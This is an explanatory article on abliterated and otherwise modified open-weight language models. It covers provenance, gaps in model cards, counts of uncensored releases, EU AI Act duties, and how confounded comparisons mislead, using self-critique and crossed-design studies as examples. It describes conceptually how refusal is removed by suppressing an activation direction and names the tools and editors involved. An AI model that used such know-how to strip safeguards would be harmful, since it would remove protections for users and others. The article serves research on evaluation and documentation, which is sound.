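# Modified open-weight models: documentation, provenance and confidence in comparisons

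## Modified open-weight models and how they are compared

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama model families are examples. Open-weight releases made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. Many people who download these models publish altered versions, and some alter a model so that it stops refusing requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original releases of this kind on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026.

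Suppose a researcher puts the same questions to one of these altered versions and to the official original, and gets different answers. The loss of refusal is the obvious explanation, but the person who altered the model may also have trained it on new data, stored it at lower precision to save memory, or packaged it with a file that garbles the prompt. They may also have started from a model other than the official original. Any of these can change behaviour, and the researcher can't tell from a table of scores which one did.

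### Weights, checkpoints and parents

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Developers who publish them usually withhold the training code and data, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls most public releases "open-weight" rather than "open source". Publication cannot be undone, because even if a hosting site deletes a model's page, nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere.

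A checkpoint is one saved set of weights together with its configuration files. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 is a single checkpoint in Qwen3, which covers models of many sizes and versions. Researchers run experiments on individual checkpoints. A checkpoint's files include the chat template, which turns a conversation into the exact text that the model receives. The parent model of a modified checkpoint is the official release it was made from. The editor is the person or account that made the change, and a modified release is what the editor publishes.

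Descent here means inheritance of weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made by training, quantising or merging another model's weights, but not if it only shares an architecture or some code. Lines of descent can be long. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face as family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants, in a tree of five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantised copies.

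Fine-tuning continues a model's training on additional data, either by updating the model's own weights or by training a small add-on, called an adapter, that runs alongside them. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so there is no single original to compare the result with. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision. The aim is usually to preserve the model's behaviour, but it can still change. Weight editing makes calculated changes directly to chosen weights, usually without further training.

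Hugging Face has no category for weight editing. Uploaders name the parent model themselves, and Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lists four recognised relations to it: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. Someone uploading a directly edited model therefore either uses a label meant for something else or names no parent.

### Abliteration

Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it largely stops refusing requests. It grew out of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They traced refusal to a single direction in each model's internal activations (roughly, one pattern among the many that the activations can form), and found that suppressing it changed most other test results little.

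Later research has complicated that account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examined eleven categories of refusal and found distinct directions for different categories. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two 2025 studies with similar implications. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a model's refusal from its internal recognition that a request is harmful. The word "abliterated" on a download page therefore describes the intended result but does not identify the edit, and two editors who use it may have changed different things.

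### Three questions about one difference

If a publisher says a model file is an unaltered copy, a cryptographic hash can quickly confirm it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and the slightest change to the file produces a different code. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared hashes to confirm that the weight files in a copy of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from a public mirror were identical to those in the official release.

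Modified releases are harder to verify because their weights differ from the parent's by design, so their hashes differ too. A researcher cannot tell from a mismatch whether the release is a light edit of the stated parent or an edit of some other model. The researcher needs the checkpoint's provenance, which is a documented history of its parent, who edited it, what they changed and any later conversions.

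A modified model's files can be genuine even when it is unclear how they were made. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared two parent models with their modified releases and hashed every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) and chat template involved. The audit established which files the experiment ran on, but not how the editor, an account named huihui-ai, had produced the modified ones. Fafuła lists the lack of a full public procedure among the study's limitations. Establishing how the files were produced would require method disclosure, which is a public account of the modification detailed enough for someone else to repeat it, or at least to classify it.

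Even with the right files and a known edit, a difference in results may come from something other than the edit. This happened to Fafuła twice. A pilot study compared a parent with a modified version after different tools had quantised the two, and its headline finding did not hold when the study was rerun on unquantised checkpoints. In the main study, the modified Gemma release included an older chat template that garbled the instructions given to the model, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the parent's template. The files were genuine in both cases, but the two models ran at different precision in the pilot and received different text in the main study.

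### Benchmarks and KL divergence

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a fixed scoring rule. Four of them come up repeatedly in work on modified models:

- MMLU tests knowledge, with four-option exam questions in 57 subjects.
- MMLU-Pro, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built as a harder successor, tests knowledge and reasoning with about 12,000 questions in 14 fields and up to ten options each.
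- GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems.
- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with 817 questions in 38 categories.

MMLU is no longer much use for ranking the strongest models. Several score above 90%, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent frontier reports leave it out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that 29 of 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Saturation is less of a problem when comparing a parent model with its modified version, because the aim is to detect a change in score rather than to find the best model. But if the parent already scores near the maximum, the benchmark can show little improvement.

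In the main version of TruthfulQA, a modified model can score lower than its parent because it refuses less, even if its factual knowledge is unchanged. The model writes out an answer, and Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a parent that declines a question gets credit that a modified version can lose by attempting an answer. The multiple-choice version gives no credit for declining, since it scores the probability that the model gives to the true reference answers. TruthfulQA was also the only benchmark on which Arditi and colleagues saw a consistent drop after their edit. They pointed out that several of its categories, such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

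Average scores have another weakness, which is that opposite changes cancel. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), quantised models kept similar accuracy to their originals although individual answers had flipped, because nearly as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Researchers therefore also compare the two models' predictions directly, and the usual measure is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Felicio averages over *T* positions:

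$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Here *p*ₜ(*v*) is the original model's probability for token *v* at position *t*, and *q*ₜ(*v*) is the altered copy's probability for the same token after the same preceding text. If the two models' probabilities are identical everywhere, the result is 0.

Suppose the vocabulary at a single position has two words, "yes" and "no". The parent gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the modified version gives 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or 0.2301 − 0.1386 = 0.0915. Exchanging the two models gives 0.1046, so a KL figure means little unless the researcher states which model came first. The figure measures the size of a shift but not its consequences, and both models in this example still prefer "yes". The sum runs over one shared vocabulary,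 so the formula suits a parent and its modified version, which normally split text into the same tokens. It does not apply directly to a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which have different vocabularies.

### What cancels in each comparison

A modified model's score can be treated roughly as *P* + *E* + *T*, where *P* is the parent's underlying performance, *E* is the effect of everything the editor did, and *T* is the effect of packaging and testing (numerical precision, chat template, prompt and software). The parent's own score is then *P* plus its own *T*. Real effects may not simply add up, and the same edit can affect different parents differently, but the sum still shows which unknowns cancel when one score is subtracted from another.

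A matched pair is a parent model and its own modified version, tested under identical conditions. Subtracting one score from the other removes *P*. If the conditions are identical, it also removes *T*, which leaves *E*. Fafuła used this design, giving both models in each pair the same material and the same prompt through the same software. It is the natural way to look for off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour or ability that the edit was not meant to cause. However, a matched pair measures only the effect of the edit as a whole. If an editor removed refusal and also fine-tuned the model on novels, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference each change caused.

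Comparing two modified versions of one parent also removes *P*, but it leaves only the difference between two edits. Suppose one version scores 70 and the other 66. The lower one may have lost four points, the higher one may have gained four, or both may have fallen from 75. A researcher can distinguish these cases only by testing the parent. The comparison also hides any change that both edits introduced. To attribute the gap to the editing method, a researcher also has to know both methods and that the releases do not differ in other ways, such as extra training or a later conversion.

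When two modified models have different parents, comparing their scores cancels out little beyond the shared test conditions, so the difference can be a misleading measure of the modifications' effects. In results published by Arditi and colleagues, an edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU and an edited Gemma 7B scored 51.8%, a gap of 28 points. The unedited parents scored 79.9% and 51.7%, so the gap was almost the same before editing.

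Comparing only the edited models can also hide differences in how much their scores changed. On TruthfulQA, the edited Yi 34B and the edited Llama-2 70B scored almost the same, at 51.9% and 51.8%, but Yi had dropped 3.5 points from its parent's score and Llama-2 only 1.0. The test has 817 questions, so a one-point drop could easily be chance, and so could part of the difference between the two drops.

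Researchers can avoid this problem by also measuring both parents and comparing the two changes rather than the two scores. Fafuła did this with Gemma and Qwen, and never compared the two families' scores directly. Comparing changes removes the effect of each parent's starting level, but the changes could still differ because the edits did. To attribute the difference to the parents, a researcher must assume that the edits were the same. Both of Fafuła's modified releases came from a single editor, which makes a common editing method plausible, but without a published procedure it remains an assumption.

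## What model pages disclose and what is lost in copying

Modified models are often released without a published account of how they were modified, including the two that Fafuła tested. On Hugging Face, the main public record of a release is its model card, a text file that the uploader writes and the site displays as the model's front page. Surveys of these cards have found that a lot of information is missing, even for popular models.

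### What uploaders write down

Model cards have become more common. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found cards for 39.6% of the 55,280 models on the site in July 2022. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found them for 66.4% of about 3.03 million models by September 2026. The real rise may be smaller, because the 2022 count left out empty cards and the 2026 count included any card file, whatever was in it.

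*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed check of what model cards contain. It covers the 500 most-downloaded models for sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. For every card, four annotators marked each of the 39 elements in Hugging Face's template as fully, partly or not covered, and a majority vote settled the result. About 68% of the models had no information on training data, 85% omitted the training process and 59% gave no hyperparameters, which are the settings that control training. These models are classifiers, so the percentages may differ somewhat for chat models. Models with more downloads tended to have fuller documentation (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that less popular models are documented even less fully.

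*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from a wider range of models and coded eleven subjects on each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone, which makes it hard to write a program that collects one particular fact from many cards.

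The two surveys seem to disagree about evaluation, since Kadasi and colleagues found no information on it for about 74% of their models. The samples differ, and Mamirov and colleagues counted a subject as present even if it was only mentioned in passing. Neither survey was designed for modified releases. The eleven subjects do not include the parent model or the change made to it, so a card could cover them all without saying where the model came from. The template's only line for a parent, "Finetuned from model", is optional.

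Documentation of parent models has also been getting worse. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, trained annotators examined 2,875 heavily downloaded models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% by 2025. This decline matters less for a matched pair, because both models share the parent's training.

### Methods and parents of modified releases

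*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined modified releases as part of a study of models without safeguards. Two security professionals read the models' descriptions, tags and configuration files, and recorded a development method only where they agreed. These sources named the script used to edit 180 of the 548 abliterated models (33%), and stated even the general kind of training for only 562 of the 1,620 models made by training or fine-tuning (35%).

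10a Labs' figures look better because they use a less demanding test. Of the original uncensored releases in its data, 21% carried no sign of the technique, and a further 17% could be identified as abliteration but not tied to a particular tool. Together, these groups contain roughly 1,300 releases. The other 62% are not necessarily repeatable, since a tool's name does not show which version or settings the editor chose. Some releases also combine methods. 10a Labs describes one model, which Venice.ai commissioned, as the product of both fine-tuning and a direct weight edit.

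Parent models are a little easier to find than methods. For *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) searched for compact and derived language models in May 2026 and collected 191,375 repositories (the folders of files behind model pages). Of these, 53.5% had a named parent model and 46.8% had a licence tag. Some of those without a named parent are original models, so the share with a missing parent name is lower than 46.5%.

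A family name such as "Llama" is enough to sort a catalogue, but a matched comparison needs the exact checkpoint. An expert reviewed 200 records of research papers for the same study. Of these, 79% had enough evidence to place the work in a model family, but only 28% clearly supported a single primary family.

### How many releases and how many copies

10a Labs searched Hugging Face by keyword and crawled the pages of prolific accounts, finding 17,727 candidate repositories. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted them in a single pass and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Nobody checked the sorting against human judgements or measured its error rates, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

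There are about 2.4 compressed copies for each original, but the number varies widely between accounts. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from huihui-ai, the account whose releases Fafuła tested. Those originals average more than nine copies each, while everyone else's average fewer than two. Copying is also more concentrated than editing. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and only 24% of the accounts that produced originals also redistributed models. The person who posted a compressed file is therefore usually not the person who edited the model, and may know no more about the edit than the downloader does.

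10a Labs could not establish which developer's model 777 repositories, or 6.3%, were based on. Most were repackaged copies of models with invented names and no parent listed in their metadata. The study only needed to identify each model's broad origin, so the number whose exact parent checkpoint cannot be identified is probably higher.

Lin and colleagues had earlier found 11,598 uncensored models. The total is close to 12,360, but the two studies counted different things:

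| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | Early March 2026 | 1 July 2025 |
| What counts | Releases whose safety behaviour someone deliberately removed, with copies, merges and datasets | Any language model without proper safeguards, including official ones |
| Sorting method | One pass by GPT-5 | A machine-learning classifier using descriptions and declared links between models and datasets |
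| Total | 12,360 | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 (66%) | 8,647 (74.5%) |

The wider definition includes models that nobody uncensored, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official release that came without moderation and is the most downloaded entry on the 2025 list. The later study also covers a surge in new models. At the monthly rates 10a Labs gives, about 1,500 of the later study's 3,471 originals appeared after October 2025, when the other study's data had already ended. Comparing 3,471 with 11,598 would be even worse, because about three-quarters of the 11,598 are compressed copies.

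Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had labelled uncensored, and all 84 were uncensored. But both studies found models through names, descriptions and declared links, so either could have missed a release with an uninformative name and no description or declared links. The worst-documented models are therefore probably under-represented in both.

### One release, four people

The following chain is imaginary, though each step in it is ordinary.

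Suppose Ana downloads an official chat model, edits its weights so that it stops refusing requests, and uploads the result with "abliterated" in the name. She knows which version of the parent model she used, which tool and settings she chose, whether she did any extra training, and how many attempts she discarded. Her model card only names the parent and says that the new model is abliterated, so the other details remain in her memory or on her computer.

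Ben runs an automated conversion service. He quantises Ana's model and publishes it in GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. His page links to Ana's but labels the model "quantized", the same label a compressed copy of the official model would have. Lu and colleagues recommend recording what a model is separately from how it is packaged, which would prevent this confusion. Ben may also leave out which version of Ana's files he converted, what software he used, and whether he changed the chat template. If he leaves out the version and Ana later corrects her release, readers can't tell from his page whether his copy includes the correction.

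Chloe copies one of Ben's files to her own account under a shorter name and writes no card. Her page has no link to Ana and shows only the date of her own upload. Comparing hashes would still show that the file is identical to Ben's, if someone thought to do it. If Chloe had quantised the model again, the hashes would differ and could not connect her file to his.

Finally, Dev installs Chloe's copy with Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model from a short name. The package comes with its own precision and template, which Dev does not inspect. He compares the model with the official version running at full precision and reports a difference between "the original" and "the abliterated model". His readers can't tell whose edit he tested, or separate its effect from the effects of compression and the template.

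Installation through Ollama is common. 10a Labs examined the documentation of 1,643 applications built on uncensored models and found references to Ollama in 43% and to direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. An application can also hide the model's name. Lin and colleagues learned from user discussions that Muah.AI, a role-play service, offered two openly available models under the names "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)".

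If Ana deletes her page, her description of the edit goes with it, while Ben's and Chloe's copies stay online, and any gap in the record can become permanent. Something similar has already happened further down the chain, where Triangle104, a Hugging Face account that had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared after 10a Labs collected their data. Copies of the models persist elsewhere. Tests on the weights can sometimes identify a model's parent when the record is lost, but the settings and discarded attempts are much harder to recover.

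### Why so little is recorded

None of these studies asked editors why they write so little, so the reasons are partly guesswork. The clearest evidence concerns platform rules. Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small applications that need a card with configuration details to run, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found cards on 99.5% of them. Models work without a card, and a third have none. Requiring a card therefore gets people to supply one, but it doesn't ensure that the card is informative. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) noted in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face did not check a card's content or structure at publication.

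Much of the work also comes from people with little reason to document it. In 10a Labs' data, 61% of producers had published a single uncensored model. At the other extreme, one redistributor, a student, had more than 26,000 models of all kinds on the site, too many to describe by hand. Mamirov and colleagues point out that thorough documentation takes staff and time even at companies, and remains largely voluntary.

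Secrecy is another possible reason. Companies may hold back training methods and data sources to protect a competitive advantage, as Mamirov and colleagues argue. An independent editor may want to protect a reputation for having a better technique, and outsiders have had to trace one private method through recovered software. Lin and colleagues found that about a quarter of the uncensored models behind commercial web services had licences that ruled out such use, and an operator using one of these models has good reason not to name it. Editors rarely hide that they removed refusal, since users find these releases through the terms "abliterated" and "uncensored", but they leave out how they did it.

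### Whether EU law requires more

The EU's AI Act imposes documentation duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, a provider must prepare technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers who ignore them since 2 August 2026.

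Someone who edits another company's model is very unlikely to count as a provider under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that a modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm) for the modifier to count as a provider. The indicative threshold for such a change is more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) still gives the one-third figure as the Commission's position. Abliteration, which usually needs no retraining, falls far below that threshold.

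The guidelines do not quite rule out treating the removal of refusal as a significant modification. They are not legally binding, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects what counts as significant to be assessed case by case. A regulator could argue that removing refusal from a very capable model changes its systemic risk, however little computing power the edit took. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg went further in 2025 and proposed that jailbreaking and related interventions should count as substantial modifications, though the Commission's test suggests the opposite.

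Even an editor who became a provider might not have to explain the edit. Free and open-source models without systemic risk are partly exempt, so their providers need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. An edit made without new training data would add almost nothing to either.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that a third party who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, and that the accuracy-reporting duties for these systems apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Because the rules cover systems with particular uses, they would not normally apply to someone who only uploads edited weights.

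So far, model pages contain little about the Act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces, and found 1,394 with relevant references to it. Most of those statements were about who is responsible for complying, not how anyone had complied.

### What automatic model cards can supply

Software might write model cards when the people who modify models won't. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a language model the files and papers associated with 48 models and compared the cards it produced with the originals. About 54% of the generated cards were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section.

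The test was favourable because Toma and colleagues chose popular models whose existing cards ran to at least 1,000 words and excluded fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies. Associated papers contributed most to the quality of the results, while configuration and tokenizer files made little difference. A typical abliterated release may have no other text files, and these may be identical to the parent's, because a weight edit doesn't change a model's architecture. A program that reads only the text files could then describe the parent accurately and miss the edit.

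A modified model's card can also mislead readers by repeating text from the parent's card. Toma and colleagues left out derivative models partly because their cards often mix descriptions of the parent and the derivative. The card for a modified model could therefore describe safety training that the editor has since undone, or list benchmark scores that nobody has measured on the new weights.

A more structured approach is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licence and sources. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every inventory had the required fields, but those cover only the basic structure of the record. Information about limitations, safety risks and environmental impact was sparse or missing, because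 the tool that generates the inventories can extract only what a repository already contains.

Automatic tools can still list files and formats, compute hashes, copy a declared parent and licence into standard fields, and show which fields are empty. To capture the method, software has to record it while the work is being done. Erfan and colleagues describe one such system, AIBoMGen, which produces a signed record during training that includes the datasets, the software environment and hashes of the files. A similar log from an editing tool would preserve the parent's hash and the settings, and Ben and Chloe could pass it on without understanding it.

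## Four model families modified by four different accounts

Missing records of how models were edited do the most harm when a study compares releases with different parent models. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested whether small models can recognise and correct their own harmful answers. They used four abliterated models from Hugging Face, and the one made from Qwen did much worse than the others. Qwen itself may be the reason, but a different editor made each of the four releases, so the edit may explain the result just as well.

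### The self-critique experiment

Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model learns to criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles, and a second stage of training then reinforces the behaviour. Chacón Menke and Tan used only the criticising and rewriting, prompting the models to do both without further training. They chose abliterated models because the effects of an official model's safety training would have been hard to distinguish from those of self-critique. All four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, small enough for consumer hardware.

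The prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Chacón Menke and Tan drew 15 at random from each of six categories and gave the same 90 to every model. Each model answered a prompt, analysed its answer for anything harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal, and then rewrote the answer using that critique. HarmBench's own classifier model labelled the original and rewritten answers as harmful or not.

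| Parent model | Harmful first answers | Harmful revised answers | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.7% | 8.9% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.0% | 18.9% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.9% | 26.7% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 81.1% | 56.7% | 30% |

After revision, Qwen still gave 51 harmful answers out of 90, compared with 24 for Gemma, the next highest. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the Qwen release behaved differently from the other three.

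The evidence for the paper's main finding is weaker. Chacón Menke and Tan credit the DeepSeek model's success to the reasoning it writes out before answering. The DeepSeek model finished with 8 harmful answers and the ordinary Llama model with 17, a gap close to the limit of what chance could produce. The ranking also depends on the measure. DeepSeek's rate of harmful answers fell by a larger proportion, but Llama's fell by more percentage points (51 compared with 38) because it started much higher.

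The drop within each model does not depend on who edited it, since the same checkpoint wrote both versions of the answer. It is less clear whether the critique caused the drop. The rewriting prompt also told the model to refuse politely if the question was harmful, so a model could give a safe final answer even if its critique missed the problem. A run with the rewriting prompt and no critique would have shown how much the critique added.

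### Two explanations for Qwen

In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Chacón Menke and Tan report that Qwen often failed to detect harmful content when it criticised its own answers. They suggest that its "abliteration process or inherent model characteristics" interfered. In the abstract for their later presentation at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, they report that Llama-based models improved significantly while other architectures "struggled with harm detection post-abliteration". They conclude that success may depend on a model's architecture and reasoning abilities, and no longer mention the editing process as a possible cause.

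Footnotes in the first version link to the four releases. The Llama model came from mlabonne, the DeepSeek model from stepenZEN, the Gemma model from IlyaGusev and the Qwen model from huihui-ai, whose releases Fafuła also tested. The paper says all four were made with one technique, removing a single activation direction, and cites a public guide by Labonne. It does not report which tool or settings each editor used, or whether the other three followed the guide. The Qwen release's name ends in "v2", which suggests that huihui-ai had made at least one earlier attempt. Another attempt might have scored differently.

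Model family and editor are confounded because each family was modified by a different account. The two vary together, so the data cannot show which one matters. The possibility that huihui-ai's edits damage a model's ability to recognise harm fits the four results as well as an explanation based on Qwen does.

### Family, edit and interaction

An edit may also affect one family more than another. A slightly fuller model of a score allows for this:

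$$Y_{ij} = \mu + F_i + E_j + I_{ij}$$

Here *Y*ᵢⱼ is the score of family *i* after edit *j*, and *μ* is the overall average. The family effect *F*ᵢ is how far family *i* tends to be above or below that average, and *E*ⱼ is the same for edit *j*. The interaction *I*ᵢⱼ is the remainder specific to one combination of family and edit. If an editor also changes the packaging, such as the chat template, the effect of that change is part of *E*ⱼ or *I*ᵢⱼ.

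Now compare Llama after edit A with Qwen after edit B:

$$Y_{LA} - Y_{QB} = (F_L - F_Q) + (E_A - E_B) + (I_{LA} - I_{QB})$$

Chacón Menke and Tan report the number on the left but none of the three on the right. Adding more families would not help if a different editor modified each one. Four families and four editors make 16 possible combinations, and the study observed only four of them.

Self-critique lowered the harmful-answer rate by 51 points in the Llama release and by 24 in the Qwen release. In the table below, edit A is mlabonne's procedure and edit B is huihui-ai's. The two outer columns contain the real results. The two middle columns illustrate the difficulty with invented results for a case in which each editor had also applied the same procedure to the other's model.

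| Explanation | Llama, edit A (real) | Llama, edit B | Qwen, edit A | Qwen, edit B (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the family matters | 51 | 51 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the edit matters | 51 | 24 | 51 | 24 |
| Edit B harms only Qwen | 51 | 51 | 51 | 24 |

All three rows fit the published results, but they have very different implications for choosing a research model. Qwen would be a poor choice if the first row is correct, but a good one if the second is, as long as the researcher avoided edit B.

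A crossed design fills in the middle columns by applying both edits to both families. The interaction is then a difference between two differences:

$$(Y_{LA} - Y_{LB}) - (Y_{QA} - Y_{QB})$$

This is zero in the first two rows. In the third it is (51 − 51) − (51 − 24) = −27, meaning that the choice of edit matters for Qwen but not for Llama.

The design only works if the methods are documented well enough for "edit A" to mean the same thing in both families. It should also include the unedited parents and more than one run of each combination. With one run of each, the four results are just enough to calculate the average, the family effect, the edit effect and the interaction, so they can't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the edit.

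### What crossed experiments have found

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) used a crossed design to measure side effects. It has complete results for three parent models edited with three public tools, and scores for the unedited parents, all from the same test software at the same precision. The largest contrast is on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems. The table gives the change from the parent's score, in percentage points, for two parents and two tools.

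| Parent model | Tool that searches for its own settings | Tool that makes a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 1.5 9B | −18.81 | +1.51 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.15 | −0.91 |

The choice of tool changed Yi's score by about 20 points and Mistral's by less than one. The interaction is therefore about 21 points, roughly eight times its standard error (the typical error from using a limited set of questions). Yi lost only 0.38 points with the third tool, so its large loss came from the combination of Yi and the searching tool rather than from either alone.

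Suppose two researchers had each seen only half of this table. The first has Yi from the searching tool and Mistral from the single-pass tool, and finds losses of 18.81 and 0.91 points, so Yi looks much more fragile. The second has the opposite pairings and finds that Yi gained 1.51 points while Mistral lost 0.15, so Yi looks slightly more robust. Both measured their models correctly, but they reach opposite conclusions because each compared families modified with different tools. The self-critique study's comparison of families has the same problem.

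Young made each edit only once and ran the tools with their default settings. The 21 points could therefore partly reflect an unlucky search on Yi or poorly suited settings, and a second run might have done less damage.

A later and larger experiment shows how much repeated runs can differ. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), Young tested whether newer models keep more of their refusal behaviour after editing. He compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models, using four methods on most pairs and five on the smallest. All the edits had the same nominal search budget and the same rule for choosing the final version.

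Whether the newer model kept more refusal than its predecessor depended on the pair and the method, so someone who tested one pair with one method could have reported either trend. With one method, the newer Qwen model kept 34 percentage points more refusal than its predecessor, while the newer Gemma model kept 26 points less. In OLMo, a family whose training data is also public, the newer model kept 37 points more on average under three related methods and 2.5 points less under a fourth. The source of the prompts also mattered. In the Gemma pair, the same three methods left the newer model with 49 points more refusal on a set of requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on four public prompt sets.

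Young then repeated all ten edits of the smallest pair with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a search. The standard deviation between runs was about 9 percentage points for a single edited model, or about 13 for the difference between two models. Of the 16 comparisons between an older and a newer model under one method in the four larger pairs, only five showed a difference more than twice that size. Under another reasonable assumption about how the variation behaves, only one did. These figures measure refusal, not self-critique, so they cannot serve as error bars for Chacón Menke and Tan's results. They do show that chance partly determines how an edited model turns out, even when the parent, the tool and the budget stay the same.

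### Versions of a treatment

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences had this problem long before anyone edited a language model. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) use surgery as their main example in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. If some surgeons are better than others, "the effect of surgery" on a particular patient has no single value, because it depends on who operates.

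The usual theory of cause and effect relies on potential outcomes. Write *Y*ⱼ(*a*) for what would happen to patient *j* under treatment *a*. The consistency assumption holds that if patient *j* really received treatment *a*, the outcome that doctors observed equals *Y*ⱼ(*a*). This connects the theory to data, but it requires *Y*ⱼ(*a*) to be one definite number. VanderWeele and Hernan therefore add a second label, *k*, for the version of the treatment. The versions make no difference if

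$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for every patient } j \text{ and all versions } k \text{ and } k'$$

This condition is called treatment variation irrelevance. It often fails outside simpler medical cases. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed, which includes mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner, with or without supplementary feeding. A baby's weight at three months could depend on how long the mother breastfeeds and whether the baby gets supplementary feeding.

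The self-critique study used models from four families, each abliterated by a different account. One of the models performed poorly after abliteration. This alone doesn't show that its parent was especially easy to damage, because the way the account modified it could also be the cause.

VanderWeele and Hernan also point out that versions can matter for one outcome but not another. In Young's results, Yi scored 66.5% on MMLU after modification with the searching tool and 67.3% with the single-pass tool, but the two GSM8K scores were 20 points apart. A researcher who checked only MMLU might have concluded that the tools were interchangeable. Similarly, a good score on general knowledge is weak evidence of an edited model's ability to recognise harm.

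VanderWeele and Hernan prove that researchers can estimate the average effect of a treatment without knowing which version each patient received, provided they account for anything that influences both the choice of treatment and either the outcome or the version. A patient's health plan, for example, may affect both whether the patient has surgery and which surgeon operates. The result is an average over the versions in use at the time, which is useful to a patient who cannot choose the surgeon. A large sample of matched pairs could provide a similar average for someone who downloads whatever abliterated release is available, but it would become out of date as editors adopted new tools.

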